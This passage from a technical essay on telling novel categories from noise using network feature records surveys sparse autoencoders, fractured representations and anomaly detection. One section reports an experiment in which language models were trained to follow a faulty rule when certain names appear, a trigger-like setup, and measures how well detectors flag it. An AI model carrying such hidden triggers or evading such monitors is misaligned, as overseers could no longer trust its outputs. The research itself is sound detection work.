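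This is a problem for the proposal, which relies mainly on general nodes such as "animal" to separate new categories from noise. A feature that detects only one word scores as well on the usual measures as one that represents a general category. A sensible precaution would be to run the same extraction on a randomized copy of the network and distrust any kind of feature that appears in both, much as Filan compared trained networks with shuffled ones. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess games in which trained networks yielded considerably more meaningful features than random ones.

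Researchers are still looking for better units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that existing candidates have limitations and proposes a sparse autoencoder variant intended to find features faithfully and stably. Stability matters here because a record of which features act together is of little use if a second autoencoder would divide the same activity differently.

### Concepts in several pieces

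A more basic objection is that the network may not contain one node per concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores the same concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if unrelated concepts interfere with one another.

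Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a drawing of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred small networks by choosing the images they liked. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so it draws one picture, and the activity of each hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout by gradient descent, starting from random weights, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

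The two networks were very different internally. Left-right symmetry appeared in early layers of the Picbreeder network, but only in the final layer of the trained network. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network would look more orderly if they examined it differently, but combinations of neurons and random changes to many weights also showed disorder.

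Suppose the eight-feature network likewise stored one pair of leg features for cats indoors and another for cats on grass. A fox on a patio might activate the front-leg feature from one pair and the back-leg feature from the other. Neither group would be complete, so the procedure would classify the fox as noise. Entanglement could cause the opposite mistake. If eyes also activated the wheel features, a face in the static might complete an unrelated group.

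It is unclear how far the skull result generalizes. A network that draws one picture gains little from reusing what it learns, but a classifier trained on thousands of animals may do better by storing one representation of legs and reusing it. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that a simple network will learn broad, shared distinctions first. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison comes from a toy domain and that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem.

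Filan's thesis contains a case that supports their general concern. Networks trained to predict rewards in the video game CoinRun had low errors on test data, but they did not represent the relevant features adequately and predicted badly in unusual scenes. For one edited scene, one network predicted a reward of 9.8. After 128 small adjustments to the pixels, nearly the whole picture looked random, and the prediction had risen to 1,217. Filan's tools exposed these failures but did not clearly show what the networks were computing instead. Good performance on familiar inputs therefore does not guarantee that a network contains a useful graph.

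One response is to change the training. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) trains a network on its main task while also rewarding it for internal activity that an autoencoder can compress. Storing a concept once instead of in several copies should make the activity easier to compress. However, some redundancy would have to remain for noise detection, because without it there would be no incomplete groups to detect.

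### Looking for features absent from the record

An experiment by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (April 2025) comes close to the last two steps. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they tried to detect unusual behaviour from a model's internal activity. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names ("Alice-like") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others ("Bob-like"). The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

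The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with names they had not seen. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, and another measured how isolated a prompt's activity was compared with its neighbours' activity. Others estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the activity were replaced. The detector closest to the proposal used a sparse autoencoder and counted how many features were active on a new prompt but had never been active on the trusted ones.

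That count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance at 0.741. The distance did better on Mistral, at 0.816. Results depended heavily on both the subject and the model, as the averages over all the detectors show:

| Subject | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

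On city populations, the same detectors worked well for one model and no better than guessing for the other. This may be partly because Llama generally learned the faulty rules less thoroughly, which left less to detect. But detection also failed on some subjects where the model had clearly learned the rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may serve as weak detectors where the stakes are low.

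The sparse autoencoder added little. Across tasks and layers, the results of its feature count correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so breaking the activity into features apparently led to the same distinctions. The detectors had done better on most subjects in an easier version of the experiment, in which every trusted prompt used the same name, but they had probably been reacting to the name itself. A record of a network's activity can therefore reflect superficial differences as readily as important ones.

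Counting unseen features also differs from looking for unseen combinations. Every feature of the aeroplane in the eight-feature example had been active before, on birds or on cars, so its count of unseen features would be zero. Static that happened to activate one unseen feature would get a higher count than the aeroplane. Johnston and colleagues used only meaningful questions, so their experiment doesn't test how any of the detectors would treat a random string of characters.

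### What a test of the whole procedure would need

None of these experiments runs all four steps or measures how well the result separates new categories from noise. Such a test would need at least four kinds of input: familiar images, damaged familiar images, new categories and static. It would also need to report an AUROC for new categories against static alone, and to repeat the procedure without pruning and on a network with shuffled weights. If the shuffled network did equally well, the score's success would be due to simple properties of the images, such as how many features they activate, rather than to the structure the network had learned.

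The test should include new categories that activate almost nothing, like the diatom in a system trained only on mammals and vehicles. The record is no use for these, because a nearly blank pattern has no groups to inspect. Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a separate detector of generic "interesting image content". If it finds a region of interest where the classifier has unusually few active features, that region may contain a novel object. Plain static should also activate few features, but it should contain no region of interest. To learn what makes a region interesting, the detector would have to be trained on a wide range of objects and meaningless patterns, so it would add more of the prior knowledge that the pruned network lacks.
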